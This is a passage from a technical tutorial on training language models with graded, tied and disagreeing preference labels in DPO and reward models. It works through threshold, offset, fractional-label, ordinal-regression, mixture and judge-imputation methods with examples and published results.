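The Rao-Kupper model has one threshold on each side of zero, which separates ties from wins. A five-level scale needs one more threshold on each side, where "slightly" turns into "much". With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2, the verdicts have these probabilities:

| True margin | Much better | Slightly better | Tie | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
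| d = 0 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.119 |
| d = 1 | 0.269 | 0.354 | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| d = 3 | 0.731 | 0.193 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.007 |

If a script merges the grades into better, tie and worse, it takes more verdicts to estimate d equally well. Fisher information, which measures how precisely verdicts can estimate d, puts the increase at 8% when d = 0 and 24% when d = 1. At d = 3, the merged labels require nearly three times as many verdicts, because almost every one is then "better". So if judges follow this model, the grades add little information when two responses are nearly tied and a lot when one is much better.

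### Requiring a larger lead

The simplest way to use a grade is to subtract an offset m from the margin inside DPO's loss, with a larger m for a stronger preference:

−log σ(d − m).

The Llama 2 team tried adding an offset to the reward model loss based on how much better annotators rated the preferred response. The offsets were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Amini, Vieira and Cotterell applied the idea to DPO in 2024 and called the method DPO with an offset (ODPO). Its gradient weight is σ(m − d), where m is the offset and d is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. At d = 1, the weight is 0.88 for an offset of 3 and 0.50 for an offset of 1, compared with 0.27 in plain DPO.

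σ(d − m) is the probability that the judge's estimate exceeds m, so an offset treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". Like plain DPO, it sets no finite target for the margin. Tied pairs would get an offset of zero, which is the same as plain DPO, so they still need half-votes or a tie model.

A related method, from the HelpSteer2 team, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 instead of shifting the margin, so stronger preferences count as more votes. If six raters find one running plan slightly better and three find the other much better, plain DPO gives a margin of 0.69 in favour of the first plan. With the scaled loss, the first plan gets 6 votes and the second gets 9, which gives a margin of 0.41 in favour of the second.

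In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama models on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to compare the models' answers with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. With 8 billion parameters, DPO with offsets proportional to the grade won 54.8% of the time (95% interval 51.4% to 58.2%), and their reproduction of ODPO won 52.8%. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 50.6% and 51.4%. Any benefit from offsets alone appears to be small, and each method was trained only once.

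### Fractional labels

Another approach turns the grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, and splits the vote accordingly:

−Z · log σ(d) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−d).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = Z. A tie has Z = 0.5, which is the same as giving each response half a vote. "Slightly better" might have Z = 0.75, so the loss is lowest at d = log 3, or about 1.10. When Z = 1, there is still no finite d that minimizes the loss. Apple's developers described such soft labels in 2024, with values such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades of preference.

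Where should these numbers come from? Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, define Z as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response. Their one assumption is that the estimate is unbiased:

E[ Z | x, y₁, y₂ ] = P(a random person prefers y₁).

For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response and the form allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, a judge could answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.8. The paper proves that such a distribution exists for any scale that runs from 0 to 1. It also suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

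Under this assumption, finer labels leave the expected loss unchanged and only reduce the noise around it. They provably never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise and appears in standard bounds on how well a model generalises. The proof covers DPO as well as reward models.

The assumption conflicts with the threshold model. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2 and labels of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the average label at d = 1 is 0.665, while σ(1) is 0.731. Training on these labels would give a margin of 0.69 when d = 1 and 2.25 when d = 3. Both margins are too small by roughly the same proportion, so retuning β would correct most of the error.

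Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the idea by training two small reward models on labels with different levels of detail. They sampled the labels from preference probabilities estimated by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the small models' average accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs come from outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
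|---|---|---|
| win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the tie, and the two extra grades add less than a point. The experiment can't show whether human labels are unbiased, because the sampling procedure made the experiment's labels unbiased.

A second experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. With 0, 25, 50 and 75% ties, the Llama model scored 76.6, 76.7, 75.5 and 77.5% on RewardBench, and the Gemma model scored 83.2, 84.9, 82.8 and 82.4%. These differences are small and follow no pattern. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the models trained on each mixture of ties and clear pairs scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than those trained on clear pairs alone. The ties also made the models much less overconfident. For Gemma,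 the cross-entropy against the large model's probabilities fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties.

When trained only on ties, both reward models collapsed, with RewardBench accuracies of 44% and 49%. Their loss was 0.693, or log 2, the same as for a model that gives every response the same reward. In DPO, training on the same data would have no effect, because all margins are zero at the start and the half-vote loss has no gradient there.

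### Learned thresholds

The Rao-Kupper model and fractional labels both have parameters to tune. Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper model because it adds one, and would need more for five levels. Their own fractional label for "slightly better" is 0.75 in the paper's advice to annotators and 0.8 in its experiments. A developer can learn the thresholds from the data instead of choosing them, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

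Their method is ordinal regression, a standard technique for ordered categories. Let L and U be the lower and upper thresholds of the recorded level, with L = −∞ for the lowest level and U = +∞ for the highest. The probability of that level is

P(level) = σ(U − d) − σ(L − d),

and the loss is −log P(level). In a reward model, d is the difference between two predicted rewards. The DPO version uses DPO's reward margin instead, and with three levels and symmetric thresholds it is the same as DPO-RK. Afsharrad and colleagues write out the DPO version in an appendix but leave testing it to future work.

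For five levels, with z running from −2 to 2, the code is short:

```
t1 = exp(a1)                      # a1, a2: learned numbers
t2 = t1 + exp(a2)                 # keeps the thresholds in order
cuts = [-inf, -t2, -t1, t1, t2, inf]
L, U = cuts[z + 2], cuts[z + 3]
loss = -log(sigmoid(U - d) - sigmoid(L - d))
total = sum(loss over batch) + lam * 2 * (t1^2 + t2^2)
```

The gradient weight is σ(U − d) − σ(d − L). A judge might later compare the two unlabelled training plans and call the one with intervals slightly better than the one with long slow runs. With thresholds L = 0.5 and U = 2, the target for this pair is d = 1.25, halfway between the thresholds. The loss is 1.35 at d = 0 and 1.03 at the target. The table compares the weight on this pair under each method.

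| Margin d | Plain DPO | Offset, m = 1 | Fractional, Z = 0.75 | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.85 |

Only fractional labels and ordinal regression reduce the margin when it grows too large for a pair graded "slightly better". Ordinal regression pushes it down more strongly, so it is also more sensitive to a careless grade.

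Without the last line of the code, the thresholds can grow forever. At a margin of d = 1.25, the level between the thresholds 0.5 and 2 has probability 0.36. Doubling the margin and both thresholds raises that to 0.64, although the judge's verdict hasn't changed. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair is inside its correct interval, scaling up the margins and thresholds together always lowers the loss. They therefore penalise the squared thresholds, and found training unstable with a penalty weight λ below 0.1. In DPO, larger margins mean a larger departure from the reference policy, so λ would probably need tuning together with β.

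The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two training sets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, beating the best of the offset, scaled and soft-label losses by 0.2 to 4.1 points. In the other five, it trailed the best method by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Separate positive and negative thresholds did worse than symmetric ones in 10 of the 12 combinations. Each result comes from a single random seed.

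The clearest advantage is in predicting the grade. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses gave, at best, 16.1% and 48.7%.

The paper also reports that the average size of a ranking error fell by 87% compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, from 3.83 to 0.50. This number is hard to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds also limits how large the rewards can become, which may have shrunk correct and incorrect margins alike. Smaller margins alone wouldn't reduce the number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282.

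A second loss in the paper, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for every threshold that d is on the wrong side of. Its printed formula appears to have an off-by-one error, because it gives the weakest win the same loss as a tie. For positive levels, the score should be above the threshold with the same index, not below it.

### A separate scale for each prompt

All of these methods assume that a stronger preference is also more reliable. But if two running plans differ only by a spelling mistake in one of them, nearly everyone would prefer the corrected plan and call it only slightly better. If 99% of people prefer it, Bradley-Terry implies a margin of 4.6, which is above the table's "much better" threshold of 2.

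A model can separate the size of a difference from the noise in judging it. Khorasani and colleagues start from a version of Bradley-Terry in which each prompt has its own noise scale s, so the first response wins with probability σ(gap/s). A gap of 0.46 with s = 0.1 then gives the same 99%. A vague prompt, which different raters read differently, would have a large s. Their loss combines this scale with an offset m that depends on the grade, in one of two ways:

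advantage-only: −log σ( d/s − m )

whole-residual: −log σ( (d − m)/s ).

In the whole-residual version, the offset m sets the lead that the winner needs, and the scale s sets how sharply the loss changes around that point. With m = 1, the winner needs a lead of 1 at any scale. When s = 0.5, the gradient weight falls from 1.76 at a lead of d = 0 to 0.04 at d = 3. When s = 2, it starts lower and falls more slowly, from 0.31 to 0.13. In the advantage-only version, the scale also changes the required lead, which rises from 1 to 2 when s = 2.

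Wins and losses alone can't reveal s, because doubling both the gap and the scale leaves every probability the same. Known offsets can help only if they can't all be written as differences between one set of scores for the responses. Suppose plan A beats plan B with an offset of 1, and B beats C with an offset of 1. If A beats C with an offset of 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 explain all three offsets, and the scale remains unknown. If A beats C with an offset of 3, no such scores exist. Adding the whole-residual terms (d − m)/s for A–B and B–C and subtracting the one for A–C then cancels the rewards and leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/s = 1/s. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, when the terms themselves are known, s can be found if and only if no set of scores explains the offsets.

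In practice nobody observes those terms, and most HelpSteer prompts have only one pair, which isn't enough to identify a scale, so the method pools data across prompts. It trains five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and uses each one to compute margins for the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt, and the developer freezes the network before training the final policy. Its predictions may partly reflect errors in the auxiliary policies, so a high scale doesn't prove that raters disagreed.

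The best version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length in tokens. The table shows how often each 8-billion-parameter model beat plain DPO on the same 800 HelpSteer3 prompts.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Offsets only | 54.8% |
| Offsets and learned scale | 55.8% |
| Offsets and length normalisation | 56.6% |
| All three | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 58.9% |

SimPO is an existing method that normalises for length and uses no reference policy. The scale adds one point on its own and nearly nine when combined with length normalisation. This may be because differences in response length distort the fitted scales, which the paper proves can happen in a simple case. The explanation is tentative because each method was trained only once. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each method's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The full method had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%,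 against 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO. The comparison isn't quite even, because the method needs five extra policies and the researchers didn't fully retune the baselines.

### Ranked lists with equal ranks

Some forms have judges rank several responses at once. The usual way to train on a ranking of k responses is to split it into k(k − 1)/2 pairs. For example, five responses ranked 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 give nine clear pairs and one tied pair, which can use a half-vote or a tie loss like any other tie.

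Long lists can get too much weight because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A ranking of ten responses gives 45 pairs, so 20 such rankings contribute as much to the loss as 900 separate comparisons. The pairs also aren't independent, since a judge who wrongly puts the worst response first creates nine wrong pairs. Dividing each pair's loss by the number of pairs in its list makes every list count as one comparison, which is arguably too little for a ranking of ten. A reasonable compromise is to multiply each pair's loss by 2/k, where k is the number of responses in the list, so that the list has a total weight of k − 1. This matches the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as k − 1 successive choices of the best remaining response.

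Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, avoid splitting the list into DPO pairs. Their method, f-RPO, treats each response as a good example to the extent that it beats others, and as a bad example to the extent that it loses, with more weight on large differences in rank. The weights add up to one in each role, so a longer list doesn't count for more. In one version, the loss for five ranked responses is

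−½ [ 0.40 σ(r₁) + 0.26 σ(r₂) + 0.07 σ(r₃) − 0.19 σ(r₄) − 0.54 σ(r₅) ],

where r₁ to r₅ are the implicit rewards from best to worst. The middle response has almost no weight, since its wins and losses nearly cancel.

The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses ranked by a reward model. They report that two versions of f-RPO consistently beat earlier ranking methods, including a Plackett-Luce form of DPO, in both ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text. But they assume that no two responses are equally good, and they kept only lists with clearly separated scores. To handle ties, a developer could average the weights of the tied positions, so that two responses tied for second place each get 0.165. This is the same as averaging the loss over both possible orders, as a half-vote does, but it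 is untested. Another option is the Davidson-Luce model of Firth and colleagues, which extends Davidson's treatment of ties to choices among several items.

### When raters use the scale differently

The main objection to graded labels is that one person may call a response "much better" when another would call it "slightly better". At d = 3, a cautious rater who uses "much better" only above a threshold of 4 instead of 2 chooses it 27% of the time, compared with 73% for the rater in the earlier table. An offset or a fractional label would then depend on who judged the pair.

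Liu, Pan and colleagues reply that individual errors cancel out across a crowd. They cite a 1907 article by Francis Galton, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. Errors cancel out this way when some people guess too high and others too low. If most raters avoid the ends of the scale, their average is biased too. Defining "slightly better" as 75% agreement gives raters a common standard, but it also asks them to predict other people's opinions rather than report their own.

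Afsharrad and colleagues tested robustness by moving labels one level up or down at random. Even when they moved every label, the average RewardBench score was 84.6%, against 84.3% for the original labels. They describe this as systematic noise, but a cautious rater shifts labels consistently towards the middle, while random shifts largely cancel. The test also never turns a win into a loss, so most of the information about direction survives. (With 75% of labels moved, the score was 80.8%, lower than with all of them moved. Differences of a few points between methods in these experiments may therefore be chance.)

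A more direct remedy is to learn separate thresholds for each rater but keep a shared margin for each pair. This requires rater identities, which public datasets often lack, and enough labels per person to estimate the thresholds. If raters received pairs at random, a simpler option is to convert each grade to its rank among that rater's own labels. A developer who can do neither can merge the grades into better, tie and worse, which loses little information about close pairs and removes the disagreement over "slightly" and "much". Raters may still differ in how readily they call a tie.

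## When a tie hides disagreement

Raters who agree on what "slightly better" means may still want different things. Suppose the developer sends the unlabelled pair of running plans, one with intervals and one with long slow runs, to a hundred people. Each person has to pick a plan, and the votes split 50:50. Perhaps nobody cared which plan they got, so everyone picked at random. Or perhaps half of them want to get faster, half want to avoid injury, and each half would dislike the other plan. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also allows for a mixture, in which people have lasting differences and the forced choice hides some ties.

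DPO can't distinguish these cases. The raters affect its average loss only through each plan's share of the votes, so an even split trains the model towards d = 0, whatever caused the split. No other loss can distinguish them using the same data, because both populations produce the same pooled winners.

Averaging votes into a soft label can also erase the difference between annotators who agree on a tie and annotators who disagree. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, four tie votes and a two-two split both become 0.5.

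A tie button helps distinguish indifference from disagreement if the developer keeps its results separate. Under the Davidson model with ν = 1, indifferent raters would call the two plans tied 50% of the time, while two equal camps with margins of 4 and −4 would do so only 21% of the time. A 21% tie rate on one pair doesn't show that raters disagree, since indifferent raters who rarely use the button (ν = 0.27) would produce the same rate. But both tie models predict the most ties at d = 0, so if the votes on a pair split evenly and it has far fewer ties than other evenly split pairs from the same form, the raters probably disagree.

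### Three populations with identical pairs

Suppose A is the interval plan, C is the slow plan, and B is a compromise that mixes the two. In one population, all six orders of A, B and C are equally common. In another, half the people rank A over B over C, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, but nobody in the second ranks B first. The table adds a third population, in which everyone is indifferent and answers each question at random.

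| Question | Everyone indifferent | Six firm orders | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two plans: which is better? | 50:50 | 50:50 | 50:50 |
| All three plans: which is best? | A, B and C 33% each | A, B and C 33% each | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% |
| A or B, asked twice: same answer? | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Of those who chose A over B, how many choose B over C? | 50% | 33% | 100% |

Rankings of three responses reveal opposed camps, but they can't distinguish indifferent people from a group evenly split among six firmly held orders, because random ranking also produces every order equally often. Asking the same person again distinguishes the two cases. The last row shows that labels on different pairs also help if the developer knows which ones came from the same person.

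### A compromise that nobody wants

Training all three populations' pairs towards d = 0 leaves B as likely, relative to A and C, as it was under the reference policy. But with slightly different preferences, DPO can favour the compromise. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. They pooled the comparisons without recording who made them, and the resulting model produced lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys.

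The same thing happened with a language model and two simulated judges, one that preferred short sentences and one that preferred long ones. The trained model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either judge's own model did. When a single simulated judge preferred both short and long sentences, training correctly produced both lengths.

A numerical example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows how the middle wins. Three equally common types of people assign these rewards to summaries:

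| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium beats short with probability (σ(1) + σ(−3) + σ(1))/3 = 0.503, and beats long equally often. DPO therefore learns a margin of 0.013 in favour of medium, although medium's average reward is 0.33 lower. In the pooled votes, this pair would look almost tied.

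Medium is the wrong answer only if strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Two of the three types prefer it in each comparison, so a majority vote would choose it too. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward, which gives strong preferences more weight, but they also say that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question.

Pooled votes have another problem that doesn't depend on this choice. DPO ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, so its ranking can change if the developer samples alternatives differently, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that sampling alternatives differently could change the ranking in 306 of them and the top option in 136.

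### What two responses hide and three reveal

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study when anonymous choices can reveal the mix of preferences in a population. They assume that each response has a list of features ψ, such as relevance and style, and that each person has a list of weights w. The person's reward for a response is the weighted sum w·ψ. A person choosing among several responses picks each one with probability proportional to exp(w·ψ), which for two responses is the Bradley-Terry model. They aim to recover the distribution of w across people.

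With pairs, this can be impossible. Suppose half the people have weights w and half have −w, and let z be the first group's margin on some pair. The first response wins with probability

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½.

The answer is the same for every pair and every w, including w = 0, where everyone is indifferent, so more data of the same kind can't help. Uneven splits have the same problem. If 60% of people have weights w and 40% have −w, the result for every pair is the same as if 20% had weights w and 80% were indifferent. In general, we can learn from pairs only how many more people hold a taste than hold its exact opposite.

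A third response breaks this symmetry. Suppose the first group's rewards for A, B and C are s, 0 and −s, and the second group's are the reverse. Then B is the top choice with probability

1 / (1 + eˢ + e⁻ˢ),

which is 33% at s = 0, 24% at s = 1 and 12% at s = 2. B's share therefore shows how strongly the two groups disagree.

The choice probabilities for small z show why. A response with reward z beats one response with reward 0 with probability ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …, which has only odd powers of z after the constant. Its average over people therefore includes the mean of z but not the mean of z², which reflects the spread of preferences. Against two responses with reward 0, the probability is 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 + …, so the average does include the mean of z².

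Chidambaram and colleagues take the full result from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. If each person chooses the best of three or more responses once, those choices identify the whole distribution of w, and nobody has to rank the rest. The theorem requires infinitely many people. It also requires that the distribution of w not have extremely heavy tails, that the responses' features vary in every direction, including by very small amounts, and that the responses people see not depend on their preferences. The last condition fails if, for example, a product shows users what they already like.

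"Ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle means choices among three responses, not win, loss and tie verdicts on a pair, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also relies on features that all prompts share. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that when each item has its own free strength, even rankings of three items can't identify a mixture of two types. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that pairs can identify a mixture of two types except in a vanishingly small set of cases. According to the 2026 review, this holds with at least five items and comparisons between all of them. Two equal and opposite camps are one of the exceptions, and prompts in preference datasets rarely have five responses with every pair compared.

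### Sorting raters into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a training method, EM-DPO, which learns a separate policy for each of K types without knowing who belongs to which. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, estimate the probability of each type. This is proportional to the type's current share of raters times the probability that its policy gives to all of the rater's choices.
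2. Update the shares by averaging these probabilities, then train each policy on everyone's choices, weighted by the probability that the rater belongs to its type.

For example, suppose two types of rater are equally common and a rater has chosen the faster running plan twice. If the first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second type's gives 0.3, the rater belongs to the first type with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. Both choices then count mostly towards training the first policy.

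The main test used Mistral 7B and simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once from two or three short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the best-matching policy for each personality preferred the right description.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
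| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices from three options helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but achieved only part of the improvement that knowing the types would give. The improvement isn't purely due to identifiability, since a choice from three options also contains more information than a choice from two. The researchers report no error bars.

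In a second test, with simulated survey respondents from four countries, EM-DPO's separate policies were barely more accurate on average than a single DPO policy (73.5% versus 73.0%), though EM-DPO's reward margins were larger. The method also requires keeping K models in memory, and its result can depend on the initial grouping.

For a product that can run only one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies by limiting regret, which is the reward a group loses by not having its own policy. Training repeatedly gives more weight to the group with the highest regret. The worst group's regret was 1.73 in the survey test, compared with 3.18 under plain DPO, and 3.44 in the personality test, compared with 4.14.

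### What a rater's identity buys

Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about raters, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward. Linking just two labels to the same person allows a partial correction. Let d be the average margin across people and V its variance. Then the first response wins with probability of about

σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Plain DPO uses only the first term.

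To estimate V, let p be the first response's share of the votes and s the probability that the same person would choose it twice. The variance of people's individual win probabilities is s − p², and dividing this by σ′(d)² gives an estimate of V. If everyone is indifferent, s = 0.25 and V = 0. With two equal camps at margins of 2 and −2, s is 0.395 and the estimate is 2.3, but the true value is 4, so the method detects the disagreement but understates it. A model trained on linked labels from different pairs can predict s, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

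The correction may be too weak to change a ranking. At the strength the theory suggests, it can reverse the order of two responses only if V is above 4. In the summary example, V is 3.6 for medium against short, so medium would still rank first. Stronger corrections worked better in Shirali and colleagues' simulations.

If every type labels every pair, an exact solution is possible. The loss excludes any pair on which the types disagree, and for the rest it is −log σ(n·d), where n is the number of types. In the summary example, all three types choose medium over short with probability 0.025, and short over medium with probability 0.069. The log of the first probability divided by the second is −1, and dividing by n = 3 gives the correct average margin of −0.33. But only 9.4% of the comparisons are unanimous, so the loss discards more than 90% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that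 with more than three types, every loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard disagreements.

They tested the unanimous loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively. The trained policy agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for plain DPO. But the simulation drew new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so these results don't account for the labels discarded along the way. An alternative that wastes fewer labels is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the pairs using the average and then run ordinary DPO.

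Few public datasets support any of this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In PRISM, by contrast, no two people rated the same item, and HelpSteer2 does not include annotator identities.

### When one person is torn

A single person can also be divided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model someone with several priorities and add up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if the total evidence is small. They are in conflict if the total is large but split almost evenly between the options. For example, scores of 0.06 and 0.02 differ by 0.04, as do scores of 0.40 and 0.36, but only the second pair suggests a hard choice. A runner with a race in four weeks and a sore knee might be torn in this way between the interval plan and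 the slow one.

A reward margin contains only the difference between two responses' rewards, so it can't represent conflict. Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when a form forces undecided people to choose and the learner assumes Bradley-Terry. If undecided people flipped a coin, the learned rule lost 0.5% of the available utility on average but 21% in the worst case. If they favoured the option most like themselves, the rule lost 2.6% on average and 39% in the worst case.

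In small simulations of people choosing by five known features, letting them report indecision made learning much faster. In one setting, the error in the learned weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices that followed Bradley-Terry exactly. The error was 0.34 when the learner dropped the undecided answers, which is another reason not to drop ties. Separate buttons for conflict and indifference made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so one "can't decide" button may be enough, though real people might overuse it to avoid effort.

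### Choosing what to do with an even split

The developer can keep training the 54 human ties from the audit towards d = 0, since raters with opposing preferences would mostly have picked winners. Forced choices that split evenly are more likely to reflect real disagreement, as are the 14 pairs in the repeat sample where a new rater chose the opposite response.

To check whether a tie hides disagreement, the developer could ask 20 people to compare the pair twice, some time apart and with the order of the responses swapped. About 10 would repeat their choice if everyone were indifferent, compared with about 16 if the group consisted of two camps with margins of 2 and −2. If the choices aren't stable, d = 0 is the right target, and half-votes or a tie loss will train towards it. People who are torn may change their answers too, so the developer could also ask whether the choice was difficult.

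A margin of d = 0 can be correct even when disagreement is stable. If the two camps are equally large and care equally, A and C have the same average reward. But we can't tell from the A–C votes how a compromise such as B should rank.

Separate policies make sense when the same split recurs across many prompts and the developer has several labels per rater and can identify which group a user belongs to. If only certain requests cause disagreement, adding the missing information to the prompt takes less work. Adding either "I want a faster 5K" or "I keep getting injured" would make one of the two running plans clearly better. For the original request, the best response may be to ask what kind of running the user has in mind.

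If one policy must serve everyone and nobody knows the user's preferences, the developer has to decide whose interests count and how much. Plain DPO goes by how many annotators prefer each response, averaged reward models account for how strong those preferences are, and limiting regret protects the worst-served group.

When the file has neither rater identities nor choices among three responses, the developer needs new labels to find out what an even split means. Assigning each rater a random ID takes almost no effort and makes all of that person's labels more useful. If privacy rules out even random IDs, asking raters to pick the best of three responses is the better option, although it gives them more to read.

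## Training on pairs nobody labelled

A language model can write two answers to any prompt for almost no money, but labelling the pair costs more. The audit has only 150 pairs that nobody paid to label, whereas a developer who keeps generating answers may soon have ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled one.

Entering these pairs as ties would pull d towards zero without evidence that d is near zero. Suppose people would prefer the first response in 80% of a group of pairs, and a random quarter of the pairs are labelled. DPO on the labelled quarter learns the right margin, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Entering the other three quarters as ties lowers the first response's share to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 and the margin to 0.30. The false ties would also inflate any estimate of the tie parameter ν.

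If labels are missing completely at random, leaving out the unlabelled pairs causes no such bias and just leaves fewer pairs to train on. Any method that uses the unlabelled pairs should therefore beat plain DPO trained on the labelled pairs alone, although some published experiments omit that comparison.

### Letting a judge model fill in the labels

The usual method is imputation, in which a judge model supplies the missing verdicts. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a very small judge is enough. They took a pretrained model with 125 million or 500 million parameters, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the 30% of pairs that kept their human labels. The judge then scored both responses in each remaining pair, and the response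 with the higher score became the winner. Finally, they trained a larger model on these imputed labels, multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a confidence weight

C = 2σ(g) − 1,

where g is the gap between the judge's two scores. The weight is 0.05 for a gap of 0.1, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3.

The judge's probability p = σ(g) could also serve as a fractional label. The two options are closely related, because

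−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) = (2p − 1) · [ −log σ(d) ] + 2(1 − p) · H(d),

where H(d) is the half-vote loss. The first term on the right is the confidence-weighted loss, so a fractional label is the same thing plus a pull towards zero, and that pull is strongest when the judge is unsure. At p = 0.5, confidence weighting removes the pair from training and the fractional label turns it into a tie. The tie is correct if the judge is unsure because the two responses are equally good. If the judge is unsure because it has learned too little, the fractional label repeats the mistake of entering an unlabelled pair as a tie. Confidence weighting avoids this, but it sets no finite target for any pair, so even one with p = 0.6 keeps pushing the margin up, though slowly.

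The table compares confidence weighting using 30% of the human labels with plain DPO using all of them. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the same model's answer before DPO.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted judge labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
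| Anthropic, harmless | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Anthropic, both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The judge's labels scored higher than human labels in seven of eight comparisons, which is surprising because the judges agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of the Anthropic pairs. Noisy human labels may explain part of this, since a judge trained on many of them can average out some individual mistakes. The metric may also contribute, because each trained model competed against its own starting point, and a worse starting point is easier to beat. The starting points differed because Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each model before DPO on the winning responses, which people had picked in one arm and the judge in the other. The results also come from single runs,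 and the difference between 70.3% with 20% of the labels and 69.7% with full human labelling is too small to show which is better.

The evidence for the weighting itself is better, because the judge stays the same. When Afzali and colleagues replaced C with σ(g), which never falls below 0.5 and so treats pairs more alike, the Qwen model's average score fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. In each of six tests, keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs, with equal weights, did worse than weighting all of them. Confidence weighting also beat plain DPO trained on the labelled pairs alone, at every split they tried between labelled and unlabelled pairs.

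### When a model labels its own pairs

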